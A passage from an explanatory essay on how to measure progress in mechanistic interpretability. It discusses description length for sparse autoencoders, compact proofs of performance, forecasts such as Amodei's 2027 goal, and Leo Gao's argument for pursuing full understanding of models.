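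Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a layer's activations to a friend who already has the dictionary. For each active latent, the message has to identify the latent and give its strength. With *D* latents in the dictionary and *B* bits for each strength, the length per token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

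For an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of 25,000, and 7 bits per strength, the description length is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 original activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary could also have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they got that figure by multiplying 7 by log<sub>2</sub> *D*, which is about 1,999. Their formula adds the two, which gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin.

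The comparison favours the autoencoder in one respect, as its authors point out, because the autoencoder explains only 93% of the variance while the other two lose nothing. It also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, which total about 134 million for 25,000 latents with 768 numbers each at 7 bits per number. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token, so the savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 34,000 tokens. Savings could never offset the dictionary for every possible text, since it would have far more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

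Description length handles feature splitting better than L0 does. Suppose concepts A and B each appear on half of all tokens, independently. With one latent per concept, L0 is 1. With separate latents for "A only", "B only" and "both", L0 falls to 0.75, so a method that minimises L0 will split the concepts. But recording whether a latent is on takes an average of 1 bit if it is on half the time and 0.81 bits if it is on a quarter of the time, so the two latents take 2 bits and the three take 2.43. If A and B always appeared together, one combined latent would take only 1 bit and would be the better choice. Description length therefore gives researchers a reason to prefer one dictionary size over another, which reconstruction error and L0 alone do not.

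Description length has a serious weakness as a measure for the whole field, though, because bit counts are comparable only when they describe the same thing. Applying the formula to VPD's 205 active subcomponents out of 9,972, again with 7 bits each, gives about 4,160 bits per token. That is three times the autoencoder's figure, but it covers which weights a whole four-layer model uses, while the autoencoder's figure covers the activations at one point in GPT-2. Bushnaq and colleagues add that researchers want a short account of the computation itself, which neither kind of description quite provides. They use the description length of the active weights as a proxy and say that the field has no general measure of how simple a computation is.

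Gauderis and colleagues raise the further difficulty that an explanation's complexity depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and abilities. "This part sorts the list" is a short explanation for a programmer but useless to someone who doesn't know what sorting is. The group instead measures the structure of the decomposed model, and gives conditions under which a simpler structure guarantees a simpler explanation. This makes the measure easier to automate, but it relies on those conditions.

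The length of an explanation is also a problem. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each storing only one useful bit, and human concepts make an explanation 1,000 times shorter than the model. The explanation would still take a billion bits. At 10 bits per word and 500 words per page, that is 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Nobody could hold all of that in mind, so a description could be complete and as short as possible without anyone understanding the model.

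### Compact proofs

A proof can test an explanation more strictly than an experiment on sample texts. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation to prove a minimum level of performance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(l, M(t))\big] \ge b$$

*M*(*t*) is the model's output on input *t*, *l* is the right answer, and *f* scores the output. 𝔼 means the average over all inputs in 𝒟. If *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the proof guarantees an accuracy of at least *b*. A better explanation should make the proof shorter, the guarantee stronger, or both.

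They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models pay more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copy the number that gets the most attention. There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the group could also check every one.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
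|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers together and assume the worst | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without using the fact that some parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

Knowing how the model divides its work reduces the computation for the second proof to about one four-millionth of the first, while lowering the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. In the last two rows, a further piece of knowledge doubles the guarantee with about the same computation. Comparing proofs this way comes closer to measuring understanding than a faithfulness score does, because a lookup table can reproduce every output, but checking it takes as long as checking every input.

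*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that compact proofs can evaluate any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it. In principle, explanations based on neurons, latents and weight subcomponents could all be scored on the length of the proof and the strength of its guarantee. A forecaster would still have to decide how to weigh the two.

The main obstacle is scale. The number of 128-token texts that GPT-2 could read has about 602 digits, so they can't all be checked and the proof has to rely on the explanation of the model. Wherever the explanation is incomplete, the proof has to cover the worst case. Suppose 1,000 unexplained parts each shift the right answer's lead by 0.01 points in a random direction. The shifts usually add up to about 0.3 points, but the worst case is 10. If the lead is 2 points, the proof can't guarantee that the model is right, even though it almost always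 is.

Gross and colleagues had this problem even with their tiny models. When they slightly simplified each of several matrices, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. One remedy they suggest is to argue about typical cases instead of worst cases, but this would give up some of the certainty that makes proofs attractive. Compact proofs are currently the most demanding of these measures and the furthest from working on a language model.

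### Forecasts so far

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on it becoming a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035).

The 2027 goal concerns the share of problems that researchers detect, and they could detect most of these without explaining most of the model. Anthropic's recent move towards work with immediate safety benefits is therefore compatible with the goal. But nobody can calculate the share, because nobody has a list of all the problems. The closest substitute is to audit models with planted flaws. On *AuditBench*, agents did best with tools that only prompted the model, which is hard to reconcile with the goal being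 nearly met. As of early December 2026, the published evidence doesn't show that interpretability reliably finds most problems. The deadline, "by 2027", could mean within a month or within 13 months.

Amodei's essay also gave a rough idea of what share of a model's concepts researchers had found. Anthropic had extracted more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which gives a share of about 3%. However, only about 12 million of the latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary for that model were working, which lowers the figure to 1.2%. If there were 10 billion concepts, it would be 0.12%. The number of concepts is a guess, so the result can't serve as the starting point of a curve. The calculation also assumes that a model has a definite number of concepts.

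An older case shows how much the choice of scale can matter. By one estimate, work on the curve detectors in InceptionV1 explained about 50% of the loss but probably well under 10% of the compute used to train them, because, as in VPD's table, the last small improvements in loss account for most of the compute. Measured by loss alone, the explanation would have seemed half finished in the early 2020s.

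Extrapolating curves has produced no better dates. The line through the two GPT-2 XL neuron figures reaches 100% in 2028 only because it joins two different measures. The law fitted to the error of GPT-4's dictionaries never reaches zero.

Prediction markets need a rule for deciding who was right, which requires defining the outcome. A market on whether language models will be "fully understood" by 2035 would largely be a bet on how the judge interprets the phrase. A more useful question would specify the model and the test. For example, will anyone replace every layer of OLMo-2-1B with labelled parts, predict the activity of those parts from the labels alone, and recover at least half of the pretraining compute by the end of 2029? OLMo-2-1B's published training checkpoints would make it possible to calculate the compute figure. A "yes" would be strong evidence of progress on that model,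 though it would provide little evidence about a frontier model.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the field has made plenty of progress towards simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits. He starts from a 2022 circuit that works out which of two people a sentence refers to. It contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,600 channels in total, and left the MLPs unexplained. OpenAI's weight-sparse models now perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about six attention channels and neurons.

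The test has also become slightly stricter. The averages used in mean ablation once came from texts for the task being studied, but for the sparse models they come from the whole range of pretraining text. So a circuit for closing quotation marks can no longer rely on average activity that already indicates an open quotation.

Gao argues for persisting because understanding lasts longer than a practical fix. He compares seeking understanding to using a proper debugger on a program instead of printing a few values and guessing. Future AI systems will probably differ from current ones, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of seeing when it will stop working. He suggests building an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, and using the lessons to build an interpretable GPT-2.

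Gao acknowledges a weakness in the comparison between 1,600 channels and six. The 2022 group explained an existing model, while OpenAI trained new ones to be easy to explain. He guesses that the newer techniques can be extended to existing models. He also notes that randomly chosen neurons and connections in the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's later figure of 15% for individual weights supports this.

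Even so, the argument supports the claim that the field has moved forward. A smaller circuit that passes a stricter test is better than a larger one that passes a weaker test, and we can rank them without a common unit. But we can't tell how far the field has moved, because nobody knows how to weigh a smaller circuit against a stricter test, or either against the switch to specially trained models.

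Gao says that the strongest tests he and his colleagues can devise give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. One weaker test is to write an explanation of when each feature activates, replace the real activations with ones predicted from the explanation, and see whether the model still works. Another is to replace everything a circuit supposedly doesn't need with activity from other inputs. Gao expects progress to consist of moving to increasingly strong tests. If he is right, scores should fall every time the field adopts a stronger test, and a chart of published scores could stay flat through years of real improvement. A score stuck at zero doesn't help a forecaster either. Ho and colleagues found a similar problem with their hardest benchmarks, whose difficulty is very uncertain because few models do well on them.

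The first commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding makes sense as a goal. If it means that one person can answer any question about an AI system, the commenter thinks it is out of reach, because the system has absorbed too much detail about the world for anyone to hold in mind. Having plenty of time for each question doesn't solve this, because to be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which again requires knowing all the detail.

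A weaker goal would be answers that are very likely to be right. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this but points to self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers ablate, making it look less important than it was. The commenter also asks why this goal would still count as ambitious, since it resembles what pragmatic researchers already do. The disagreement is mostly about the goal, because the commenter likes most of the research Gao describes and wants it to continue.

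*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds a different objection, that there is more than one way to divide a model's activity into learned features. Leask and colleagues' work on dictionaries supports this. Full understanding might still be possible, since several lists of features could each be accurate, but the share of features explained would depend on which list was used.

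Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether researchers might find a good explanation for every small region of a model's inputs and still have none that covers them all. Bushnaq and colleagues designed VPD partly to prevent this. If switching on unneeded subcomponents does no harm, the subcomponents that explain one text can be combined with those that explain another, and the combined set should work for both. In principle, researchers could merge explanations this way until they covered the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

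Gao accepts that "full understanding" has no watertight definition, but replies that AI developers have made rapid progress without an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence. This is a fair answer to the claim that the field can't advance without a definition. It is less helpful for forecasting when researchers will finish, because that requires a defined end point as well as a rate of progress.
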